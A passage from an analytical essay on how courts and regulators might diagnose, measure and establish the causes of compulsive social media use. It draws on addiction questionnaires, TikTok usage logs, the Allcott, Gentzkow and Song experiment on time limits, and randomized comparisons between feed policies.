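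Neither manual contains a diagnosis for problematic social media use, as *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* points out. ICD-11 has a residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours", and the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that clinicians may consider social media use under it. But the category has no criteria written for social media, and *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* judges that there is insufficient evidence about the specific features of such a disorder. Part of the difficulty is that social media use covers different activities, and one set of criteria may not suit them all. *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies* (2025), for example, contrasts frequent checking of WeChat for friends' messages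 with like-chasing and endless browsing on Instagram or TikTok.

In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the DSM-5 gaming criteria to social media use. Psychiatrists in China interviewed 81 patients aged 12 to 19 whose social media use met the four ICD-11 requirements, 81 regular users of similar age, and 81 people who did not use social media regularly. The DSM-5 criteria were met by 79 of the patients, 13 of the regular users and nobody in the last group. Loss of control alone was a poor guide, since the psychiatrists found it in 22 of the regular users but found functional impairment in only 12.

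The patients averaged 50 hours a week on social media and the regular users 19, but this gap is weak evidence that hours matter. The study admitted patients only if they spent at least 40 hours a week on social media or games, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. It also excluded anyone with another current psychiatric disorder, such as depression. The results are good evidence that psychiatrists can tell severe, uncomplicated cases from ordinary users, but they offer little help with the cases in between, which are the ones lawyers will dispute.

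### Why someone might keep scrolling

Unpredictable rewards are the most familiar explanation for compulsive use. B. F. Skinner's experiments showed that rats and pigeons respond fast and persistently when a reward arrives after an unpredictable number of responses, and that they continue long after the rewards stop. Slot machines pay out on this pattern, and a feed resembles one because most clips are forgettable and the next might be wonderful. But rewards can be unpredictable without anyone designing them to be. A feed in plain date order and an email inbox are both unpredictable, so unpredictability alone cannot distinguish a harmful policy from a harmless alternative.

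In a habit, by contrast, a cue sets off the behaviour without much thought about the result. A user may open an app when her phone buzzes or when she sits down on the bus, before she has decided to. Habits can persist even when the reward gets worse. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn, and those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale. A habit is not a disorder (most people brush their teeth out of habit), but because of habit, opening an app forty times a day is weak evidence that the user values it.

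The third mechanism is the most relevant to the conflict between use and preference. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that "wanting" a reward and "liking" it depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stop seeking food but still show signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar on their tongues. Under this theory, cues trigger increasingly strong wanting in addiction, while liking stays flat or falls. That would fit people who scroll for two hours and enjoy hardly any of it. It also offers a possible biological basis for $p$, the chance in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that an item hooks the impulsive self. A policy trained on watch time would favour clips that raise wanting, whether or not they also raised liking.

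The evidence for this separation is much stronger for drugs than for social media feeds. Gunschera et al. (2026) warn that explaining social media use by its resemblance to addiction risks overlooking the brain and thought processes that maintain it. An expert who tells a jury about dopamine therefore explains how compulsion could arise but does not show that it did.

### Scoring problematic use

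Most research relies on questionnaires. One of the most widely used, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six items, one for each supposed component of addiction. People answer each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30.

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, reworded an earlier version of the scale for TikTok. They surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least 3 on four or more items, or if they agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok". This group made up 27% of the sample, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. The table shows the share of people who reported each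 experience at least sometimes.

| Component | What the item asks about | "Highly likely addicted" group | Everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood modification | Using TikTok to forget personal problems | 97% | 68% |
| Tolerance | An urge to use it more and more | 92% | 49% |
| Salience | Thinking about it a lot, or planning to use it | 85% | 38% |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down and failing | 69% | 27% |
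| Conflict | Harm to work or studies | 41% | 21% |
| Withdrawal | Restlessness when unable to use it | 33% | 12% |

Relapse and conflict are the most legally relevant items. Relapse is evidence that people use the app more than they want to, and conflict is the closest item to Vermont's "materially disrupts" or South Carolina's "substantially limits". But a person can qualify on the other four items alone, and most of the "highly likely addicted" group did not report harm to work or studies even sometimes. So a high total on this scale is not the same as compulsive use under those statutes, although a court could look at the answers to individual items.

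Researchers also disagree about the cut-off. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* (2026) uses a total score of 18 but notes that nobody has established a universally valid threshold. *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* uses 24, a figure based on clinical diagnoses. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* compares a liberal rule (at least 3 on four of the six items) with a conservative one (at least 3 on all six).

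The choice of cut-off matters a great deal. *Problematic Social Media Use*, a study of Hungarian adolescents by Bányai and colleagues, lists the results at each cut-off for nearly 5,800 respondents. The study had no clinically diagnosed group, so it checked the cut-offs against an "at-risk" class that a statistical model identified from the survey.

| Cut-off | Share of adolescents flagged | Share of those flagged who were in the at-risk class | At-risk adolescents missed |
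|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 17% | 0 |
| 15 | 14% | 31% | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 73% | 40 |
| 23 | 2% | 96% | 133 |

Depending on the cut-off score, the same answers from the same teenagers can yield a prevalence of 25% or 2%. Bányai and colleagues recommended a cut-off of 19. In Xie and colleagues' study, however, the regular users, whom psychiatrists had found not to have the disorder, averaged 19.5, so a cut-off of 19 would flag a regular user with an average score.

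Xie and colleagues note that published estimates of problematic social media use range from 3.5% to 25%. In November 2026, a Lancet commission estimated that more than 10% of people worldwide had problematic or dependent use of the internet and other digital technologies, according to dpa-AFX's *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen digitale Suchtfallen* (2026). The behaviours of concern include pornography use, online shopping and "cyberchondria", or compulsive searching about illness, as The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) reported. A plaintiff therefore could not fairly quote the commission's figure as the prevalence of compulsive feed use.

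### What usage logs add

Yang and colleagues then asked all 1,590 people to request their TikTok records under the right of access in European data protection law and donate them to the study. Only 107 people supplied usable records, each covering at least 90 days. Together, these records contained 4.2 million video views. TikTok's records show when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video and treated any gap above 181 seconds as a likely break.

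The logs confirmed that people estimate their own viewing time poorly. Even with a 25% margin for error, only about 60% of donors reported a range that included their actual watch time, and nearly all the others overestimated. Donors were somewhat better at estimating how often they opened TikTok, though those who got it wrong mostly guessed too low. A court that needs to know how much someone used an app should ask for the usage log.

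Several logged behaviours tracked the survey groups:

- **Watching time.** The "highly likely addicted" group averaged 1 hour 27 minutes a day, against 50 minutes for the group least likely to be addicted.
- **Returning.** The highly and moderately likely groups came back every four to five hours on average, and the least likely group every nine.
- **Time of day.** The highly likely group did 56% of its watching between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with about half in the other groups.

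Sessions lasted eight to nine minutes in every group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they finished or liked videos, or in how positive the videos were. These people seem to have had more trouble staying away from TikTok than leaving it once they had opened it, which fits poorly with a theory of harm centred on endless sessions.

The European Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding frequent opening and night-time use, so the study gives the Commission some support, though it is limited. Frequent opening did not separate the highly likely group from the moderate one. The night-time use may reflect age, because young adults may stay up later and 17 of the 39 donors in the highly likely group were aged 18 to 24, a much larger share than in the other groups.

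The researchers next trained a model to identify the highly likely group from watching time, session size, gaps between sessions and the number of positive videos watched. It correctly flagged 18 of the 39 people in the group and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 68 donors. Its $F_1$ score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that were right, was 0.55 out of 1. With watching time alone, it correctly flagged 16 and wrongly flagged 12. Adding people's answers to three questions about their habits, such as how often they checked TikTok soon after waking, raised the number correctly flagged to 25.

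Hours watched are a poor guide to which group a donor belongs to. At least 11 people in the highly likely group watched less than the average person in the least likely group, while 6 people in the least likely group watched more than the average person in the highly likely one. TikTok could probably do better with its richer data, much as gambling operators monitor accounts for markers of harm. But it would still need something to check its predictions against, because its logs don't record consequences such as a failed exam.

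### What a positive score is worth

Even a fairly accurate questionnaire gives many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Suppose that 5% of an app's users have the condition, that the questionnaire flags 80% of them (its sensitivity), and that it correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 users:

- 50 have the condition. The questionnaire flags 40 of them and misses 10.
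- 950 do not have it. The questionnaire clears 855 and wrongly flags 95.

$$\text{share of flagged users who are cases} = \frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\%$$

In the Hungarian data, the scale flagged 782 adolescents at a cut-off of 15, of whom 243 (31%) were in the at-risk class.

A statute that defined compulsive use as a score above some cut-off would therefore count 13.5% of these users as compulsive when only 5% were. A claimant picked at random from the flagged users would have a 30% chance of having the condition, so the score alone would fall well short of proving the claim on the balance of probabilities. The same score is stronger evidence where the condition is more common. In a clinic where 40% of patients have it, 84% of those flagged would have it. Claimants may also be more likely than ordinary users to have the condition, but they have a reason to score high.

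A better use of the questionnaire is to decide whom a clinician should interview. It can also support claims about whole populations, because a statistician who knows the error rates can correct for them:

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.70} = 5\%$$

A questionnaire's errors matter even less in comparisons between groups. If a different policy cut the true rate from 5% to 4%, the share flagged would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The questionnaire would understate the improvement, but it would not show one where none existed, provided its error rates were the same in both groups. The weakness is that measuring those error rates requires an agreed diagnosis to check the answers against, and there is none for compulsive social media use.

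### Does the condition exist?

Some researchers reject the term "social media addiction". Their best argument is that psychologists built the scales for measuring it by taking the symptoms of drug addiction and asking about them in a new setting, where the same words can describe something healthy, such as thinking about friends a lot and wanting to see more of them. Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded social media addiction items to ask about spending time with friends offline, and found that the usual scoring rules classed 69% of their sample as addicted to their friends. Gunschera et al. also warn against treating normal behaviour as a disease.

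The sceptics add that most of the evidence is correlational. Depression may lead people to use their phones more, or trouble at home may cause both the depression and the scrolling. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), summarises the sceptics' argument that the research relies on self-reports, that other researchers have not replicated its findings, and that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they already had other problems.

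Self-descriptions may also be unreliable. *Beyond time spent online* (2026) suggests that users may judge their own behaviour against media narratives and expert warnings, because the line between frequent and problematic use is unclear. If so, a well-publicised addiction trial could lead more people to call themselves addicted without any change in their behaviour. Yang and colleagues put 78 people in their top group solely because those people agreed that they were addicted.

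Clinicians who defend the diagnosis can reply that their patients are impaired, not just enthusiastic. All 81 of Xie and colleagues' social media patients had impaired schoolwork and family relationships, and psychiatrists rated them all at least moderately ill. There is no blood test for depression either, and psychiatrists diagnose it from symptoms and impairment. When people struggle to control their drinking because they are depressed, clinicians still treat the drinking. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a *JAMA Pediatrics* study suggesting that young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from using less social media.

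The sceptics' criticism of the scales seems right, and so does the clinicians' view of their patients. Nesi takes roughly this position. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for the small number of people who cannot stop despite significant impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. She also argues that reserving the label for this small group strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because applying it to average use shifts attention from fixing the design to diagnosing individuals. A legal test can avoid much of this dispute by leaving out the word "addiction" and requiring proof of both lost control and impairment, a combination that both camps regard as serious.

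### What a clinician can tell a court

After interviewing a claimant and the family, and checking their account against phone records and school reports, a clinician can give sound evidence that the claimant struggles to control social media use and that important parts of the claimant's life have suffered. Failed attempts to cut down are also evidence that the use conflicts with the claimant's own preferences. The clinician can also say when the problems began and which other disorders the claimant has.

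None of this identifies the product responsible. Xie and colleagues' interviews covered WeChat, Weibo, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Bilibili and other platforms together, so a patient's diagnosis did not depend on which one he used. Questions about TikTok alone, like those of Yang and colleagues, can show that a person has trouble with that app, but they cannot separate the effects of the learned policy from those of autoplay, the clips or the person's circumstances.

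Experts warned in November 2026 that features designed to keep people online can fuel harmful use, according to Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026). That may well be true, but a diagnosis cannot establish this effect, just as a diagnosis of alcohol dependence cannot show that a particular brewery's advertising caused it. A sleepless teenager who is also depressed poses a further difficulty, because Xie and colleagues would have excluded her from their study. Her psychiatrist could describe both conditions in detail and still not know whether she would be sleeping if the app had chosen its clips differently.

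## How can use that people do not want be measured?

A clinician can establish that a teenager has lost control of her scrolling, but not how many of those minutes she would rather have spent on something else. Economists have tried to estimate that number. An investigator has to find out what she planned as well as what the app logged, because the log can show that she was watching at midnight but not that she had planned at noon to be asleep by eleven.

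### How sessions can lengthen while the user loses

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, $q$ is the chance that a user's reflective self still wants more after a clip, and $p$ is the chance that the clip hooks her impulsive self. Suppose a wanted clip is worth 3 units to her ($v$) and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1 ($W$). The table shows the average results as the company changes her feed.

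| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Clips she wanted | Overrun | Session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More satisfying | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| As gripping as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 20/21 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The more satisfying feed and the more gripping feed both double the average session, but the satisfying feed doubles the user's benefit while the gripping one halves it. If the company keeps raising $p$, sessions lengthen to 30 clips, the most she will tolerate, at which point her benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can vary only $p$, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

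Real clips usually differ in more than one way. If gripping clips are also more enjoyable, raising $p$ can make the user better off up to a point and worse off beyond it, so a test shouldn't treat every gripping clip as harmful. A platform can also waste people's time without hooking them, for example with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A measure of unwanted time would miss this harm, because the viewer wants each video until she has learned what she came for.

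### What choices and ratings can reveal together

Kleinberg and colleagues model how long a user stays. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item she picks. Each item has some enrichment $e$, the value she gets from consuming it, and some temptation $t$, its immediate appeal. She picks the item with the highest choice score, and her rating afterwards depends on a similar score with different weights:

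$$\text{choice score} = \lambda_C\, e + (1-\lambda_C)\, t \qquad \text{rating score} = \lambda_F\, e + (1-\lambda_F)\, t$$

The model assumes that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. For example, if a documentary has $e=8$ and $t=2$, a cat video has $e=3$ and $t=9$, and the weights are $\lambda_C=0.25$ and $\lambda_F=0.75$, people choose the cat video (7.5 to 3.5) but rate the documentary higher (6.5 to 4.5).

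An investigator can't separate enrichment from temptation using choices alone, because many pairs of values produce the same choice score. With ratings and known weights, they could solve the two equations and find that $e=8$ for the documentary. In practice the weights are also unknown, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them from many users' choices and ratings, with further assumptions about what people would do off the platform.

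The method has not yet been tested on a real feed. Anwar and colleagues tested it on simulated users and on film ratings from the MovieLens database, for which they had to simulate the choices. They say it suits Netflix or YouTube better than Instagram, where showing someone an item almost guarantees that they consume it. A short-video app that plays the next clip automatically has the same problem. Still, the model gives investigators a good reason to ask companies for ratings and survey answers as well as viewing logs.

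### The objection that addicts are carrying out a plan

Some economists would deny that there is any unwanted use to measure. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions usually result from a consistent plan. In its model, a good is potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now makes that person consume more later, because past consumption builds up a stock that increases the appetite for it. This definition covers jogging, music and religion as well as heroin. A rational person foresees the effect, weighs the pleasure against the later harm, and sometimes decides to consume.

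Becker and Murphy argue that most evidence of apparent lost control is consistent with rational choice. Addicts may be miserable because misery led them to the addiction, and they would be even unhappier without it. People quit abruptly because a sudden stop is the best way to end consumption when present and future use strongly reinforce each other. Smokers who say they want to quit but can't are like single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. On this view, a teenager who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app might be experimenting sensibly with ways to quit. A defendant could therefore concede heavy use, distress and failed attempts to stop, and still deny that the use conflicted with the teenager's preferences.

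Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, reply that people can look ahead without keeping to their plans. They found that mothers smoked less once their state had enacted a cigarette tax rise that had not yet taken effect, so smokers do consider the future. But a model in which people overvalue the present predicts this as well. In that model, a person at time $t$ maximises

$$U_t + \beta\left(\delta U_{t+1} + \delta^2 U_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

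where $U$ is the benefit in each period, $\delta$ is ordinary discounting, and a $\beta$ below 1 shrinks everything that isn't happening now. Suppose that another half-hour of clips at midnight gives 6 units of pleasure and costs 10 in tiredness the next day, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=1$. At noon both lie in the future, so the half-hour is worth $0.5\times(6-10)=-2$, and the user plans to skip it. At midnight the pleasure has arrived, the sum becomes $6-0.5\times10=+1$, and she keeps watching. With $\beta=1$ she would get $-4$ at both times and go to bed.

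The two theories differ on commitment. A consistent planner might use an aid that makes quitting less painful, but has no reason to make smoking less attractive. Yet smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and smokers in one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Smokers also mispredict whether they will quit. Of the high-school seniors who smoked but said they would not be smoking in five years, only 31% had quit by then.

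Gruber and Köszegi could not tell the theories apart using their data on smoking and taxes. *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency* (Piccoli and Tiezzi, 2020) describes the same difficulty with the standard equation for rational addiction. A court would probably have the same difficulty with a company's usage logs, however detailed. Better evidence comes from what people choose in advance for their later selves.

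### An experiment with limits and payments

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, provides the best-known evidence of this kind about social media. The study recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and analysed 1,933 people who completed it between March and July 2020. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the study covered: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

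A randomly selected 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could set or lift one on impulse. When time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Another random draw determined whether the user could then get more time immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, but nobody had to set any.

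A random quarter of participants, chosen independently, could earn a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This is about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

Access to a tool for setting limits on apps cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 89% of the people offered the tool set limits strict enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had them in the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if people were already using the apps as much as they had planned.

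The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. Participants who had been offered it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Cutting use therefore reduced later use, as both theories of addiction predict. But participants hardly cut back before the bonus began, although a fully forward-looking person would have started early to make the later reduction easier. This early response was about 12% of what such foresight would imply, even though people predicted the bonus's lasting effect quite accurately.

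Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much use self-control problems cause in the long run. In its first three weeks the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. They assumed that this removed all temptation, and added the effect of habit. Write $\rho$ for the rate at which habit carries over from one three-week period to the next, and $\lambda$ for the extra use that each unit of habit produces. When use is steady, the accumulated habit is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times use, so the long-run effect is

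$$\frac{24.3}{1-\lambda\,\dfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}} = \frac{24.3}{1-1.15\times\dfrac{0.299}{0.701}} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The 16% is a measured effect, but the 31% also depends on the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that motivation may have faded. However, most of their alternative assumptions gave estimates above 31%.

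The average also hides large differences between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, puts the effect of self-control problems below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. A claimant therefore can't simply assume that the average applies to her.

The experiment also does not show what causes the unwanted use. Phone Dashboard did not record what people saw inside each app, and the apps it tracked included web browsers, which have no feed. The sample was unrepresentative, the pandemic had just begun, and short-video feeds have spread since. The surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

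Hoong (2021), an earlier and smaller experiment that Allcott and colleagues discuss, also encouraged people to use self-control tools and found signs of substantial self-control problems. The 2026 brief describes a 2025 experiment by Allcott and others in which leaving Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved an index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, a small gain. It also describes an analysis by Allcott, Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer that uses the random waiting times in Phone Dashboard. If temptation fades within minutes, a person who must wait before extending a limit will choose something closer to what they wanted in advance. A regulator could use that design to measure preferences inside an ordinary app.

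### Four ways to ask

Investigators can measure unwanted use through advance targets, commitments, regret or the price that people put on a world without the product.

| Measure | What an investigator does | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance target** | Asks how much a person wants to use the app next week | People know their preferences and report them honestly | Some people name a respectable number. Others forget why they use the app |
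| **Paid or binding commitment** | Offers a limit, or a reward for using less, and sees who accepts or gives up money for it | People foresee their temptation and want help with it | Overconfident people refuse. Some accept out of confusion or to please the experimenter |
| **Regret after a session** | Asks whether the time was well spent | The later judgment is the more considered one | A bad mood or an exam the next morning can spoil a session that the person had chosen |
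| **Payment to have the product vanish for everyone** | Asks what a person would pay, or need to be paid, if everybody lost the product | People can imagine life without it | It also captures fear of missing out, which needs no loss of self-control |

Commitment is the most convincing measure for a court, because the person accepts a real restriction. It probably understates unwanted use among people who don't recognise their problem. In *Digital Addiction*, the comparison group underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of recent use. The figure also depends on the tool used to restrict use. *SwitchTube*, a paper about a video app with adjustable self-control features, notes that stricter tools generally cut screen time more. A company that tests a limit users can dismiss with one tap will tend to find little unwanted use.

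Measuring unwanted use by demand for commitment can also overstate it, since some people accept unfamiliar offers by mistake. Allcott and colleagues have good evidence against this in their own study, where people kept their limits for weeks, and those who used the limits most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

Regret can show which sessions or clips are the problem. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analysed about 34,000 smartphone screenshots with an AI model that reads images. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing users' satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. But regret is a poor target for regulation, because a company could eliminate it by driving its users away.

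The price people put on a world without the product measures a different problem. A student may keep an app only because her friends use it, and wish they would all leave together. According to the 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that social media appeared to benefit users when they valued it individually, but the benefit became a net loss once the study counted the harm to non-users. Someone with perfect self-control could be in the student's position, so the measure is weak evidence of compulsion.

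### Excess use for one person

Preferred use is the amount of use a person would choose for themselves, asked or committed to in advance. Excess use is actual use minus preferred use. Suppose that a user of the short-video app watches for 90 minutes a day, and that on Sunday, after seeing her log, she chooses 60 minutes a day for the week ahead:

$$\text{excess use} = 90 - 60 = 30 \text{ minutes a day}$$

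If a user watches for 90 minutes but chooses 60, her excess is 30 minutes, or a third of her use, which corresponds to the overrun in the two-selves model. If the app improves, and she now watches for 120 minutes and chooses 90, her excess is still 30 minutes, so the extra half-hour that she wanted doesn't count against the company.

An investigator should take actual use from the log, ask users beforehand how much they want to use the system, and offer to enforce that amount as a limit. Suppose a user who averages 90 minutes a day accepts a 60-minute limit but extends it often enough to average 75. Some of the extensions may be lapses, and others may be sensible exceptions, such as watching a video a friend sent. It seems best to report both the 30-minute cut she wanted and the 15-minute cut she made. *Digital Addiction* found a large gap between the two. People's limits would have cut 53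 minutes a day across all their apps if they had held, but use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes.

About 12 of those 22 saved minutes moved to other apps on the same phone. This matters because, in Anwar and colleagues' model, the harm from using an app depends on what that use replaces. Half an hour of cat videos harms a student more if it replaces revision than if it replaces gambling.

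When averaging excess use over many users, the investigator should keep negative values. If two people's use matches their preferences exactly, but their answers err by 20 minutes in opposite directions, their measured excesses are +20 and −20, which correctly average zero. Changing the negative value to zero would produce a false average excess of 10 minutes.

Even an accurate finding that a user watched clips for 30 minutes longer than she intended does not show why she did. She might have watched for just as long if the clips had been in date order, and only an experiment that changes the ranking algorithm can rule that out.

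### When the preference itself is in doubt

Suppose that the same user chose a target of 30 minutes a day when she joined and raised it to 60 after a year on the app. If she watched for 90 minutes a day throughout, her excess has fallen from 60 to 30, and the company looks better because she now wants to watch more. But it would be wrong to ignore every preference that a product has influenced. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article about authenticity, Brown (2026) points out that nobody is born with considered desires and that other people's advice helps to form them. Brown imagines a lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. A teenager who discovers chess through a feed may want to play it just as sincerely.

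For Brown, living authentically partly means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. An investigator could therefore explain to the user how the feed chooses clips and ask for her target again after a few weeks away from the app. If her target drops back to 30 minutes, habit probably explains much of the increase. If it stays at 60, she may have come to like the app. The break could also change her target, because she may lose touch with friends or forget what she enjoyed. If her answers differ, an honest report would give her excess as 30 minutes by her current target and 60 by her original one.

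Guilt causes the opposite error, because an advance choice can describe the person someone would like to be. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives a personal example of choosing *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returning it unwatched four months later. If a user says that she ought to watch for 60 minutes, but turns down a free and flexible limit and doesn't mind watching for 90, the extra 30 minutes may reflect guilt more than conflict. Her refusal supports this reading only if the offer was a serious one. At the start of *Digital Addiction*, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limits, yet 89% of those who received the tool and some guidance went on to set binding ones. People can also refuse out of overconfidence, so a refusal should weaken a claim but not defeat it.

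Unwanted use is hardest to measure in children. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, and warn in the 2026 brief that adolescents may not yet have well-formed preferences about how much social media is good for them. Adolescents may therefore show little demand for limits even if they have worse self-control problems than adults, so a low measured excess is weak evidence that a feed is harmless to them. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older ones, which suggests the same concern.

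A target set by parents measures what the parents want. If a boy wants 90 minutes and his mother wants him to have 30, the 60-minute difference measures their disagreement. An investigator should ask parent and child separately and give most weight to the child's own attempts to cut down, which are good evidence of conflict at any age. For a child too young to have a considered view, it makes more sense to rely on lost sleep or schoolwork, as Vermont's definition does, than to invent a preferred amount of use and subtract it from the logged time.

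## How can an experiment show that the policy caused the use?

Researchers can estimate how the audited policy changes the time a group spends on a feed by randomly assigning some people to that policy and others to a comparison policy, then measuring how the two groups differ. They cannot tell from a single user's log whether she would have spent less time on a different feed.

### The outcome nobody observes

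Suppose the short-video app can run under its present policy, $A$, or a comparison policy, $C$. For each user $i$, $Y_i(A)$ is her outcome under $A$, and $Y_i(C)$ is her outcome under $C$. Statisticians call these two values potential outcomes. The outcome might be her excess use in minutes, or 1 if the app disrupts her sleep and 0 if it doesn't. The effect on her is $Y_i(A)-Y_i(C)$, which nobody can observe, because she cannot live through the same month under both policies.

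Averages are easier. If a computer assigns the policies at random, the two groups will be alike, give or take chance, in loneliness, bedtimes and everything else, so

$$\text{policy effect} = E[Y(A)-Y(C)] = E[Y \mid \text{given } A] - E[Y \mid \text{given } C]$$

The graph below shows what else affects use. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
catalogue ──┐
policy ─────┼──> clips shown ──> use ──> disrupted life
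history ────┘                    ^ ^           ^
                     interface ──┘ └── person ─┘
```

The policy affects the user only through the clips it selects, while autoplay and notifications affect her use directly. The person has two arrows because a depressed teenager may scroll more and sleep badly for reasons unrelated to the app. Use then adds to her history, so the graph repeats at the next session. Sharma and colleagues draw a fuller version in which one user's recommendations also depend on other users' data.

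Under random assignment, the policy a person gets doesn't depend on who they are. The experimenter must still choose which interface both groups get, and these invented figures for average daily minutes show why that choice matters.

| | Comparison policy | Audited policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Autoplay off** | 60 | 65 |
| **Autoplay on** | 70 | 90 |

The policy adds 20 minutes of use with autoplay on and 5 with it off. If users had autoplay on when the alleged harm occurred, the relevant figure is 20 minutes. The company could remove most of the policy's effect by switching off autoplay, which matters when choosing a remedy.

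### Compared with what?

Suppose that the app disrupts the lives of 9% of its users, and that the share would be 6% with a chronological feed, 4% with random clips and 9% with last year's version of the policy. The policy's effect is then 3 percentage points, 5 points or zero, depending on which alternative it is compared with.

Researchers often use a chronological feed as the comparison, partly because it is a real product. It suits services where people follow accounts, but a short-video app that mostly shows strangers' clips would have little to put in one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, confirm that the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching feeds changes which posts are available as well as their order. Ranking also influences whom people choose to follow, according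 to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, so the algorithm has already partly shaped a long-standing user's chronological feed.

The largest platforms in the EU must already offer a non-personalised feed, so it is feasible for them, but people may use it less merely because it is dull.

A policy trained on stated preferences, such as users' answers about whether they want more posts like this one, comes closest to the conflict the test is about. Platforms rarely collect such answers, so the policy would have less to learn from. Anwar and colleagues also warn against recommending only the most worthwhile items, because users may then leave for something worse. Their design recommends whatever leaves the user best off, given what she will actually choose on or off the platform. They prove that this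 is optimal if the platform knows how much each item and each off-platform option is worth to her. For a student with an exam tomorrow, it might recommend nothing, which few companies would accept as a workable alternative.

Last year's version is the easiest to defend as workable, since the company ran it. Comparing the current feed with that version can show that a particular update did harm, but it will show no effect if the feed was just as compulsive last year.

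American product law gives courts a way to choose the comparison. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a claimant who attacks a design must generally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Experimenters can survey satisfaction in both groups to check that users would still find the alternative worth having. The best alternative is probably the company's own model retrained on a different target, because the claimant objects to the choice of target. The parties should agree on the comparison before anyone sees the results, or each will pick the one that suits it.

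### What ranking swaps have found

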